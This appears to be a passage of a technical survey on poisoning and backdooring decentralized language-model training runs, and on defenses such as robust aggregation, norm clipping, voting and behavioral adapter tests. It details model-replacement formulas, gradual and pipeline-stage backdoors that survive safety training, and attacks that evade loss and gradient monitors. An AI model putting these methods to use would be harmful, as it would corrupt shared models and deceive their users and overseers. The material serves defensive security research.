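The remedy, cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.65, is consistent with an innocent explanation. Late in training, the useful part of each update is small, and noise keeps the parameters moving around near the best values they could reach. In the simplest model, a bowl-shaped loss with random errors in every update, the excess loss from noise is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the cut would remove a third or more of it. Low participation may have added to the noise, since averaging 16.9 updates instead of 20 gives about 18% more variance.

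A slow attack could produce the same pattern, because contributors who reverse their updates weaken the signal without reducing the noise. Lowering the learning rate would reduce the noise in either case, so the organizers couldn't identify the cause from whether it helped. They could train a copy from an earlier checkpoint on machines they trust and see whether its loss also flattens. But one machine of the minimum size for Covenant-72B would need about 17 times as long to process the same data.

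### Watching the loss and the size of gradients

Measuring held-out loss is the most direct way to detect either problem. It reveals divergence within a round or so, but slow degradation takes longer to show. Suppose honest training lowers the loss by 0.01 a day and an attack halves that rate. After two days, the loss is 0.01 higher than it would have been, a difference of two standard errors for the validation set of 10,000 documents described earlier. The organizers will recognize this difference only if they know what rate to expect.

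Gradient size gives an earlier warning of crude attacks. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* magnified some attackers' gradients a thousandfold and acknowledged that a size check would expose them immediately. The experiments deliberately omitted that check in order to test the aggregation rule.

The size of the averaged gradient is a poor sign of an attack when the attackers keep their own gradients at a normal size. In the earlier example, seven of the 16 contributors reverse their gradients. If each gradient has a signal of size 1 and noise of size 8, averaging all 16 reduces the noise to 2. The average then has a size of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, if everyone is honest, and √((1/8)² + 2²), or 2.00, under attack. The attack reduces the signal by 87.5% but the measured size by only 10%.

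Dolatabadi and colleagues' detector has a similar limit. It compares each worker's signals with a running average of earlier ones, and it caught nearly all the attacks that made training diverge. But it never flagged workers who reversed the gradients they passed back, an attack that raised the loss by 0.07.

### The cost of going back

Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards everyone's work since then. If N contributors are at work, the organizers take d hours to notice, checkpoints are C hours apart and restoring one takes r hours, an attack costs on average

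N × (d + C/2 + r) contributor-hours

The C/2 term is there because an attack begins, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. About 25 contributors submitted updates in a typical Covenant-72B round. Suppose a run has that many, saves a checkpoint every two hours, and takes half an hour to restore one. If the organizers notice the damage after one 21-minute round, the run loses about 46 contributor-hours, or 370 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per contributor. If a slow attack goes unnoticed for two weeks, the run loses about 8,400 contributor-hours. In Covenant-72B, that would have been about 190 billion tokens, or 17% of the run.

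Saving checkpoints every hour would cut the first figure by about a quarter and leave the second almost unchanged. Templar-1B achieved the same precision with less storage by keeping each round's combined update in compact form, so that newcomers could start from an old checkpoint and apply every update since. Organizers could use such a record to rebuild the model as it stood just before the attack, if they knew when the attack began.

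After a short attack, continuing with honest training may repair the model faster than returning to an earlier checkpoint and redoing the lost rounds. The attacked language models in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* recovered much faster than they had first learned. Lu and colleagues avoid a restart by skipping the malicious stage and continuing with the others, but this requires knowing which stage is malicious.

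### Finding out who did it

A rising loss shows that something is wrong with the combined update, but the combined update comes from everyone. If one enormous update wrecked the model, its size identifies the sender. Otherwise the organizers have to test contributors separately. Templar-1B's validators did this by applying one update Δ at a time, scaled by a small factor β, and measuring the change in loss:

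score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

A positive score meant that the update helped. But a contributor using the same method could get very different scores in adjacent rounds, so the validators ranked contributors against each other and tracked the rankings over time. They could compare only five contributors per round, so an attacker might have gone several rounds without being tested.

The organizers could also block groups of workers, as Baruch and colleagues suggest. With one attacker among 25 contributors, they could block half, see whether the trouble stops, and keep halving the suspects until they find the attacker, which would take about five trials. If each trial takes one round, the search takes under two hours. If the attack is slow and each trial takes two days, the search takes ten days and wastes much of the honest work done in that time. The method also assumes that the attacker keeps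 attacking. Xie and colleagues note that different workers can misbehave in different rounds, which would make the trial results contradictory.

In a pipeline, honest workers downstream of an attacker may look guilty, because a stage that receives corrupted values sends on abnormal ones even when it computes correctly. Dolatabadi and colleagues put trusted checkpoints between the stages, where a program inspects what each worker sends. When judging a worker, they discount anomalies that began before that worker's stage.

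Their rule for bans is lenient because honest machines have faults too. A worker whose signals exceed the alarm threshold a hundredfold is banned immediately. Smaller violations are counted, with a ban at five, and 100 clean steps in a row subtract one from the count. This leniency wasn't always enough. In a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which attackers sent old intermediate results, the detector found every attacker, but five of every eight workers it flagged were honest.

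## Planting a backdoor through submitted updates

An attacker who wants to disrupt training succeeds if the combined update is bad in almost any way. Planting a backdoor is more constrained, because the model must still work normally without the trigger. The attacker can easily find suitable parameters by training a private copy of the shared model on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples. The hard part is making the backdoor survive when the attacker's update is averaged with everyone else's.

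### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, solved this with the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose K contributors have equal weight, and the attacker wants the shared model to become X, its backdoored copy. Setting θₜ equal to X in the update formula and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

Δ(attacker) = (K/α)(θₜ₋₁ − X) − (sum of the honest updates)

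The first term is the change the attacker wants, multiplied by K/α so that it keeps its full size after averaging. The second term cancels the honest updates from everyone else. The attacker usually doesn't know them, so it submits only the first term, a method called model replacement.

Suppose there are 20 contributors, α is 1, and an attacker wants to raise one parameter from 0.50 to 0.53. The attacker submits −0.6, which the update formula subtracts. If the honest updates add up to zero, the parameter becomes 0.53. If each of the 19 honest contributors submits 0.1, it becomes 0.435, and the attacker doesn't get the model it prepared. Honest updates are large and similar early in training, but near convergence they are small and mostly cancel, so leaving them out of the attacker's calculation hardly matters.

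Attacking late also helps the backdoor survive. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a 10,000-round run, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared because large updates from honest participants overwrote them. Those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

### The 2018 results

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the method on a word predictor like those in phone keyboards. They treated about 80,000 Reddit users as participants, picked 100 at random for each round, and trained a network with 10 million parameters. The backdoor made the model complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is."

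One attacker was able to plant the backdoor in a single round. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. Ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker trains on altered text but doesn't scale up the resulting update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

In a test with repeated attacks, 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 achieved an average success rate of 50%, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400 to match that. (The paper's results section gives the shares as 0.01% and 2.5%. The first matches 8 participants, but 2.5% would be 2,000, not 400.) With 100 participants picked per round, one of the eight attackers is picked on average only once in 100 rounds, and there is a 37% chance that none is picked in that time. The 50% average therefore depends heavily on how long the backdoor lasted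 after an attacker was picked.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the attackers multiplied their changes by 100 and the server averaged every update as received. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both rescaled updates, which is similar to norm clipping, a defense that caps the size of each update. If one of 20 contributors has to submit an update of ordinary size, it can move the model only a twentieth as far as that update would alone.

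### Many small updates

A limit on the size of updates doesn't stop an attacker from building a backdoor gradually, by putting a small part of it into an ordinary-sized update round after round. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) capped the size of every update and gave the attacker one of the ten places in a round. A standard backdoor attack then needed 40 rounds to reach 100% success on every trigger tested.

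Gradual attacks can be hard to notice at first, even for someone who knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 organizations fine-tuning language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on private data. Each organization trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and averaged it with three neighbors' adapters. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a made-up trigger word.

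For the first 12 of 24 rounds in the 7-billion-parameter test, honest participants' models refused triggered requests about as often as in a run without an attacker. The refusal rate then climbed sharply, reaching 78% in the worst-affected model. None of the honest participants had trained on a poisoned example. Their models had absorbed part of the backdoor from a neighbor's adapter, and the participants passed it on when they shared their own adapters.

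A single attacker did so well here partly because each participant took the average of only four adapters. The attacker's adapter made up a quarter of each neighbor's average, far more than one contributor's share when everyone's updates are averaged together.

### Semantic triggers

A trigger can be a strange word, but it can also be semantic, meaning something that occurs naturally in the input. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) used a cough as the trigger for a model that recognizes spoken commands. The backdoor made the model classify other words as "stop" whenever someone coughed during them.

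Natural triggers are hard to plant because they vary. Coughs, for example, differ in length and timing. CACTUS therefore works on the model's internal representation of the sound. The attackers measure how a cough changes the representation of the word "stop" and train the model to treat the same change as a sign of "stop" when it appears with other words. Their recordings of "stop" keep the correct label, so a check for wrong labels would not flag them. The participants then exchange models directly, without a server, and each combines the models it receives.

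Feng and Stiller tested groups of ten under nine rules for combining the models. The averages over the nine rules were:

| Malicious participants out of ten | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.4% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 96.3% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 95.9% |

With three attackers, the success rate was above 85% under five of the rules and below 2% under the other four, so 51.2% is not close to the rate under any of them. Under plain averaging, the rate grew from 4% after five rounds to 31% after ten, 82% after fifteen and 95% after twenty.

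The share of attackers doesn't predict success on its own. When Feng and Stiller kept it at 30% but enlarged the group to 50, the average success rate on speech fell to 6.0%. When the task was to classify the behavior of small computers, the success rate was 25.7% in a group of ten and 30.1% in a group of 50. When it was to identify the point of view of headlines about the war in Ukraine, CACTUS averaged 71.1% and an older attack did slightly better. All of these models were small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a semantic backdoor would spread through the pre-training of a large language model.

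### Collusion

Attackers who take part in the same round can divide one scaled update among themselves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had them do this so that the parts added up to a single backdoored model. One attacker among 20 participants has to multiply its change by 20, but five attackers would each have to multiply theirs by only four, which makes their updates less conspicuous.

Some attacks also split the trigger. For example, four attackers each train on one piece of a visual pattern, and the finished model responds to the whole pattern. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies and found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger given to the same number of attackers. They point out that the usual comparison was between four attackers with pieces and one attacker with the whole trigger, yet many researchers believed that splitting made backdoors stronger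 and longer-lasting.

A set of 875 training runs on image classifiers included a comparison of adding attackers with splitting the trigger among the same attackers. Adding attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setup. Splitting the trigger, with equal tuning, changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting worked best with the pieces in the four corners of the image, an arrangement that has no obvious equivalent in text.

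In one setting, a single attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who injected it once each. The attackers scaled up their updates, so the gap might differ if update size were limited. Still, the result suggests that preventing Sybil attacks gives only partial protection when one contributor can take part in hundreds of rounds.

### How long a backdoor lasts

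Honest training tends to erase a backdoor once the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues explain that the backdoor depends on particular parameter values, which each honest update may change. In their main example, the success rate of a standard backdoor in a next-word predictor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24.

Their own method, Neurotoxin, avoids the small share of parameters where honest gradients concentrate most of their size. It confines the backdoor to the rest, which later training is less likely to disturb. In the same example, the backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and didn't reach zero for more than 170.

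The table shows how many rounds a backdoor stayed above 50% after the attacker left. The attacker had taken part in 80 rounds in the first three tests and 150 in the last.

| Trigger and setting | Standard attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three common words, 10 devices per round | 78 | 123 |
| Two common words, 10 devices per round | 54 | 93 |
| One common word, 10 devices per round | 32 | 122 |
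| Three common words, 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |

Common words make fragile triggers because honest contributors' text contains them too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar effect in images, where a backdoor triggered by green cars faded sooner than one triggered by cars in front of striped walls, probably because green cars looked more like the honest participants' pictures. Edge-case backdoors, which deliberately use rare inputs, benefit from the same effect.

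At Covenant-72B's pace of about 21 minutes per round, 154 rounds would take a little over two days. But that count comes from a small network and may not hold for a large one. Souly and colleagues observed a slow decline in their language-switching backdoor. That result is more relevant to language models, although they planted the backdoor through training data rather than submitted updates.

### What carries over to open language-model runs

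Most of this evidence comes from small models or from federated learning with many participants. Open runs have far fewer contributors, so each has more influence. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 updates per round, so each update had about 6% of the weight, compared with 1% in the 2018 word predictor. Zhang and colleagues' test with 100 devices per round shows that 1% can be enough to plant a backdoor even with a limit on update size, at least in a small network and over 150 rounds.

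Contributors to an open run can also take part far more often than phones in a federated system, which may take part only once. A backdoor planted from such a phone has to survive the rest of training without reinforcement. A contributor to Covenant-72B could stay for weeks, collecting rewards and reinforcing a backdoor until the last round. The backdoor would then have to survive only the organizers' own fine-tuning unaided.

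The attacker would have to keep getting its updates accepted. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the run's compression method, *SparseLoCo*, notes that rewards depend purely on participants' compressed pseudo-gradients. An update that combines honest training with a backdoor could still lower the loss on a validator's sample text, but it would probably score slightly worse than an honest update from the same hardware because some computation would go to the backdoor.

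An attacker in an open training run gains only part of the advantage of attacking near convergence. In the main phase of Covenant-72B, the learning rate for contributors' local steps fell to a tenth of its peak, so late honest updates were probably smaller and less likely to overwrite a backdoor. But Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median size, so an attacker's update would have had to be smaller too.

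The shared corpus helps the defenders. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that filtering wouldn't work in federated learning, partly because honest updates vary so much and partly because they expected a privacy technique to let the server see only the sum of the updates. Neither obstacle applied to Covenant-72B. But the attacker also has the corpus, so it can learn what honest updates look like and choose a trigger that no honest contributor will train on.

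Compression rules out the simplest form of model replacement, which assumes that the attacker can change every parameter at once. Each compressed update in Covenant-72B contained only 1.6% of the values, so the attacker would have to spread the change over many rounds.

However, compression also limits how much honest contributors can overwrite. Seventeen contributors who each send 64 values from a block can change at most 1,088 of its 4,096 parameters, so at least 73% stay unchanged in that round. This might help a backdoor last if it is in parameters that rarely change. But honest contributors carry the values they don't send into later updates, which may eventually change those parameters too. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

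In the decentralized reinforcement learning studied in *Hail to the Thief*, participants exchange only written answers, so there are no updates to average. The training rewards an answer for its format and final result, then reinforces every word in it, including anything an attacker inserted. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, honest participants' models learned within about 40 training steps to put an irrelevant phrase in almost every answer.

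That phrase needed no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor as defined earlier. Another attack in the paper came closer by teaching the models that 2 + 2 = 5, an error that appears only in problems that require that sum. It succeeded about 90% of the time. Limits on the size of updates don't help against these attacks, because the attackers send only text.

### An attacker with one part of the model

In a pipeline, a contributor may hold only a few layers and never see the text going in or coming out. Ersoy and colleagues showed that such a contributor can still plant a backdoor. They divided a language model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker the second. While the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker gradually added a prepared change to its stage.

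The finished model gave safe replies to about 80% of harmful requests, much like a model trained without an attack. When the request contained the trigger, the rate fell to 6%. The attack barely changed the validation loss during training, so organizers monitoring that loss would not have noticed it.

After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful prompts. In a comparison run, the attacker added the whole change at the start of fine-tuning, and safety training erased it. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from the two lead authors' employer, adds that this one-time change caused a large spike in validation loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradual injection, though, because the one-time change also went through more ordinary fine-tuning before the safety training began.

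The experiment covered one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also needed to know the starting model and which of its layers the attacker would hold. Gensyn considers knowing the model realistic, since decentralized training has to share it with participants, and suggests that an attacker who doesn't know which layers to expect could prepare a change for every possible stage.

Pre-training would be harder to attack this way. The model starts from random values and changes greatly over the following weeks, so a change prepared at the beginning would probably stop working. The attacker in the experiment also held the only copy of its stage. In Pluralis-8B, several contributors held copies of each open stage and averaged their updates, which would have diluted one attacker's change.

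### Backdoors in real runs

The researchers carried out all of these attacks in their own experiments, and none of the studies documents a backdoor in a real open run. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's validators filtered out updates that seemed poor or submitted in bad faith, such as suspected copies, but they don't report finding a backdoor. This is only weak evidence that the model has none, since neither those checks nor ordinary benchmarks would be likely to reveal a secret trigger.

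## What robust aggregation and update filters stop

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of the updates with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad ones can move the result. Update filters try to identify bad updates and leave them out. Both can stop crude disruption, but they protect much less well against backdoors, mainly because their guarantees concern the average loss and a backdoor affects only a few inputs.

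### Four aggregation rules

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately, sorts the values that contributors submitted for it, and uses the middle one. Suppose four honest contributors submit 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and an attacker submits −10. The attacker's value drags the average from 0.35 down to −1.72, but the median of all five values is 0.3. The median would be the same if the attacker had submitted 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing from an extreme value.

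Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. If up to f of n contributors may be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The rule requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so a round with 20 contributors can allow for at most eight attackers.

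Discarding 19 of 20 updates wastes nearly all the honest work. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, against 86.6% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which selects several updates by Krum's method and averages them, reached 86.2%.

Norm clipping limits the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a threshold τ, the rule shrinks the whole update to length τ before averaging, but the attacker can still choose the update's direction.

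CenteredClip, proposed by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, limits each update's distance from a reference point v, which is normally the previous round's aggregate:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is contributor i's update and the double bars mean length. If v is 0.4 and τ is 0.2 in the example, the five differences from v are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and −10.4, and clipping shortens the last to −0.2. Their average is then −0.08, so v becomes 0.32. A second pass gives 0.304, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough.

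### What the theorems guarantee

For a single round, the usual guarantee is that the aggregate stays near the average of the honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if

expected ‖aggregate − honest average‖² ≤ c × δ × ρ²

where δ is the malicious share of contributors, ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and c is a constant that depends on the rule. They also prove that no rule can do better than an error of about δρ², and that the error can be unlimited once attackers are in the majority.

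CenteredClip provably meets the definition for δ up to 0.1, with c equal to 4,000. At δ = 0.1, the aggregate could therefore be 20 times as far from the honest average as two honest updates are from each other. The proof leaves c unoptimized, and CenteredClip did far better in the paper's experiments, but the theorem alone offers little reassurance for a real run.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a tighter bound for a slightly modified Krum, with a squared error of at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. With four attackers among 20 contributors (f = 4, n = 20), the factor is 8, so the error is at most 2.8 times the typical honest deviation. With no attackers the factor is still 6, because Krum adopts one contributor's noisy update even when everyone is honest. Multi-Krum had no comparable guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues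 proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than Krum's.

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved that as the amount of data grows, the trimmed mean's error falls at nearly the fastest rate possible for any rule. But *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that in the worst case, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean are √d times the best achievable error, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters, √d is about 268,000.

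For a whole run, the guarantee is that training reaches a point where the gradient of the average loss is small. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) states it as the gradient converging to zero. At such a point, no small change to the parameters would reduce the average loss by much. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the average squared gradient over T rounds, leaving out constants, by

√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ))

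where σ² is the variance of one contributor's gradient. With 20 honest contributors, 1/n + δ is 0.05. If one of them is malicious it becomes 0.1, and the bound takes twice as many rounds to reach the same value.

Krum's original guarantee also requires the gradient to be much larger than the noise. With 20 contributors and one possible attacker, the condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* requires the true gradient to be more than 6.5 times as long as the typical error in one contributor's estimate. The earlier example had a gradient of 1 and noise of 8, so its gradient would have to be more than 52 times as long. As training converges, the gradient shrinks but the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails.

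### Rules that ignore history

A rule that uses only the current round's updates can't distinguish the small, steady drift caused by the "A Little Is Enough" attack from noise. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this limitation for every rule that gives the same result when contributors' names are shuffled in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such rule, there is a simple training problem on which the final loss stays above the optimum by an amount proportional to δσ², where δ is the fraction of malicious contributors and σ² is the variance of the honest contributors' gradients.

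The proof requires about 32 attackers for a run of 1,000 rounds, which is more than all the contributors in a Covenant-72B round. However, in an experiment on CIFAR-10, models trained with the rules lost considerable accuracy with only five attackers among 25 workers.

Tracking each contributor over time exposes the drift, because the noise averages out and the drift remains. Karimireddy and colleagues have each contributor send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of only the latest gradient. Averaging over about 100 gradients reduces honest noise roughly tenfold, so an attacker has to shrink its shift by the same factor to stay hidden. Momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules they tested, and CenteredClip with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

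Using history works only if the attackers keep the same identities. If different contributors can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, but an open run does little or no vetting. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* instead adds random checks of contributors' gradients to CenteredClip, because clipping limits the damage in each step but damage can still add up over many steps.

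### When honest contributors' data differ

All these guarantees weaken as honest updates move further apart, because the permitted error grows with ρ. Larger batches and momentum reduce random noise, but they can't remove differences that come from training on different data.

Suppose eight of ten contributors submit 0 for a parameter and two submit 1. The correct average is 0.2 if the two are honest and have different data, but 0 if they are malicious. The submissions are the same in both cases, so any aggregation rule must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. More rounds don't reduce this error if the same submissions recur in each. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* cites a proof that no method can reach an arbitrarily accurate solution under these conditions, and therefore assumes that all contributors sample from the same dataset.

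Filters have the same problem. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) describes an earlier filter that often gave honest clients with unusual data about the same anomaly scores as attackers, and that removed around half the participants in every round.

Open training runs have an advantage here because honest contributors usually work on random portions of one corpus, but some aggregation rules can still fail. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, where half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Sixteen honest workers each used one image at a time. With the median and similar rules, the model learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy, because updates from rarer digits were always in the minority. The trimmed mean and CenteredClip didn't have this limit.

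Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution about using the median or Krum for language, which has many rare words and subjects. Large batches should reduce the problem because each update then covers many subjects. In Covenant-72B, for example, one contributor's update summarized 30 steps of 192 text sequences each.

### Why a nearly honest average can still contain a backdoor

Karimireddy and colleagues do not claim that keeping the aggregate close to the honest average in every round keeps backdoors out of the finished model. They call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study.

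One problem is that a small gradient of the average loss says nothing about rare inputs. As before, e is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger and L is the average loss on ordinary inputs. Let R be the average loss on triggered ones. The gradient of the overall loss is

(1 − e)∇L + e∇R

where ∇ means "gradient of." Suppose training has brought ∇L to zero, but ∇R still has a length of 100 because the model behaves badly on triggered inputs. If one document in a million contains the trigger, the overall gradient has a length of only 0.0001. If the trigger is a secret string that never occurs in honest text, e is zero and the backdoor contributes nothing. A backdoored model can therefore meet the theorem's conclusion exactly.

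Small shifts also add up. Suppose an aggregation rule lets one attacker move the aggregate by at most 0.05 per round, and the nearest backdoored model is at a distance of 5. The attacker needs 100 rounds, or 35 hours at Covenant-72B's pace, and the aggregate stays within 0.05 of the honest average in every round. Honest training gradually erases most backdoors, so it would probably undo some of this movement, and the attacker would need more rounds. But the per-round limit only delays the attacker unless honest updates undo the movement at least as fast as the attacker adds it.

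The distance may also be short. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny alterations that make a model err. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Attack of the Tails* that if such examples exist for a network, a limited change to the weights of one layer can produce the same errors on unaltered inputs of the attacker's choice, without changing the output for a given set of ordinary inputs.

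The proof works only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the two groups combined, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model that must keep its behavior on billions of documents. But it shows that a backdoored model and an honest one can have similar parameters, which makes distance between parameters a poor measure of safety.

### The dispute over norm clipping

Sun and colleagues took the optimistic view in 2019. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 users, about 100 images each, with 30 users in every round. One of the 30 was an attacker trying to make the model read about 300 particular 7s as 1s. They assumed the attacker knew the clipping threshold and kept its updates just below it.

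In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. Clipping at 5 weakened the backdoor but didn't stop it, and adding slight random noise to the clipped updates weakened it further. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who could plan over several rounds might do better.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with backdoors triggered by inputs that honest users rarely have. In one test, the attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training pictures included other planes but none from Southwest. The test had 200 clients. Ten took part in each round, and every tenth round included an attacker.

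One study tested norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, adding slight noise, and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Attackers who could change only their training data got past clipping and the geometric median, but not Krum or Multi-Krum. Attackers who also controlled the training procedure and kept their updates within a size limit got past all five defenses. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger, because when it selected the attacker's update it discarded all the honest ones.

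The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues let honest users hold correctly labeled copies of the targeted digits, so honest training worked against the backdoor. The attack by Wang and colleagues also weakened when they gave honest clients some of the rare pictures with correct labels, though it remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of them. The result from Wang and colleagues is more relevant to an open run, because an attacker there can choose a secret string as the trigger, which honest data is unlikely to contain.

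Wang and colleagues also showed that the defenses harm honest contributors with unusual data. They gave ten honest clients correctly labeled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected their updates. Multi-Krum selected them only occasionally, when several of the ten took part in the same round. Stronger noise weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, especially on the Southwest planes.

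In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that researchers had been assuming far too many attackers. In an app with a billion installations, 25% of clients would be 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of about $25 per device. They considered 0.01% a realistic share for attackers who falsify updates and 0.1% for those who only alter training data. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5% accuracy. They concluded that simple, low-overhead defenses are enough for such systems.

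Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only disruption, so their results don't refute what Wang and colleagues found about backdoors. The disruption results also don't carry over to open training runs, where one attacker can be a much larger share of the contributors. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. In Covenant-72B, a single attacker could be one of 17 contributors, or about 6%, in round after round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks on norm clipping became effective at high shares such as 10%, which two attackers among 17 contributors would exceed.

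They also assumed that the system already prevents Sybil attacks. Covenant-72B's hardware requirement might discourage an attacker, since eight B200 GPUs cost far more than a phone, but only if each identity really needs its own machine.

### Scaling to the median length in Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues scaled the submitted pseudo-gradients in Covenant-72B relative to their median length, a method similar to norm clipping. Unlike a fixed threshold, the median adjusts as honest updates shrink during training, and a minority of attackers can't set it to any value they like.

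One attacker can still have considerable influence. If 17 updates have equal length, each can move the average by 1/17, or about 0.06, of that length. Honest updates are noisy and partly cancel. In the extreme case where they are unrelated, the average of all 17 is only about 1/√17, or 0.24, as long as a single update. The attacker's contribution would then be about a quarter as long as the whole average, and the attacker can point it in the same direction every round.

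The coordinate-wise median would not have been a practical alternative. Each contributor sent only 1.6% of its values, and the rest counted as zero. The median for a parameter would be zero unless at least half the contributors had sent a value for it, so most of the model would hardly have learned.

### Voting among separate models

CARVY-FL, a method from Nakada and colleagues, divides the contributors into groups and trains a separate model in each, instead of combining everyone's updates. The finished models vote on every answer. A malicious contributor can therefore corrupt only its own group's model.

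Voting gives a guarantee for individual predictions, which the theorems about averages don't. Suppose 20 models vote, 15 for the correct answer and four for the runner-up. Each attacker can at worst move one vote from the correct answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Five attackers could narrow the vote to 10 to 9 but couldn't change the answer. The certified accuracy for m attackers is the share of test inputs on which the correct answer leads by at least 2m votes, allowing for ties. The guarantee holds however the attackers behave.

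Nakada and colleagues tested CARVY-FL on pictures of digits and clothing with 100 simulated clients, each with pictures from only two of the ten classes. CARVY-FL uses a first round of updates to estimate which clients have similar data, then spreads those clients across groups, usually 20 groups of five. On digits with 50 training images per client, its accuracy was 90.2% without attackers, and its certified accuracy was more than 80% against five attackers. An older method that groups clients at random reached that certified accuracy against only two. A single shared model had a certified accuracy of almost zero against one attacker, and actual backdoor attacks on it by one to three attackers had a success rate of nearly 100%.

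The protection fails when about half the groups contain an attacker. With 10 or 11 attackers spread across different groups, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than random grouping, which tends to put several attackers in the same group. An attacker may also be able to influence which group it is placed in by manipulating its first update.

Voting would be computationally demanding for a large language model. If Covenant-72B's 17 contributors had formed five groups, each group's model would have received about a fifth of the computation, and users would have had to run all five. Even a unanimous vote among five models tolerates only two attackers. When generating text, several next words are often good, so honest models could split their votes and leave too small a lead for any guarantee.

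### Testing how an update behaves

Biswas and colleagues judge an update by how the resulting model behaves. They designed their defense, CHORUS, for the setting described earlier, in which 16 organizations exchange adapters with their neighbors and one attacker spreads a refusal backdoor.

CHORUS runs two tests on each adapter an organization receives. In one, the receiver shows the model an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word gets a refusal, then makes another request with the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even if the word isn't the attacker's trigger. The organizations that received the adapter compare results and decide by majority vote whether to reject it.

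The other test checks for a memorized refusal. The receiver collects phrases that the received adapter tends to produce, then measures how much more likely each becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. With a clean adapter, the probability rises sharply. A backdoored adapter already gives its memorized refusal a high probability, so the example makes little difference. The receiver rejects the adapter if the rise is less than a tenth of the rise for its own adapter. In runs with one to three attackers, the ratio of the two rises was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest participants.

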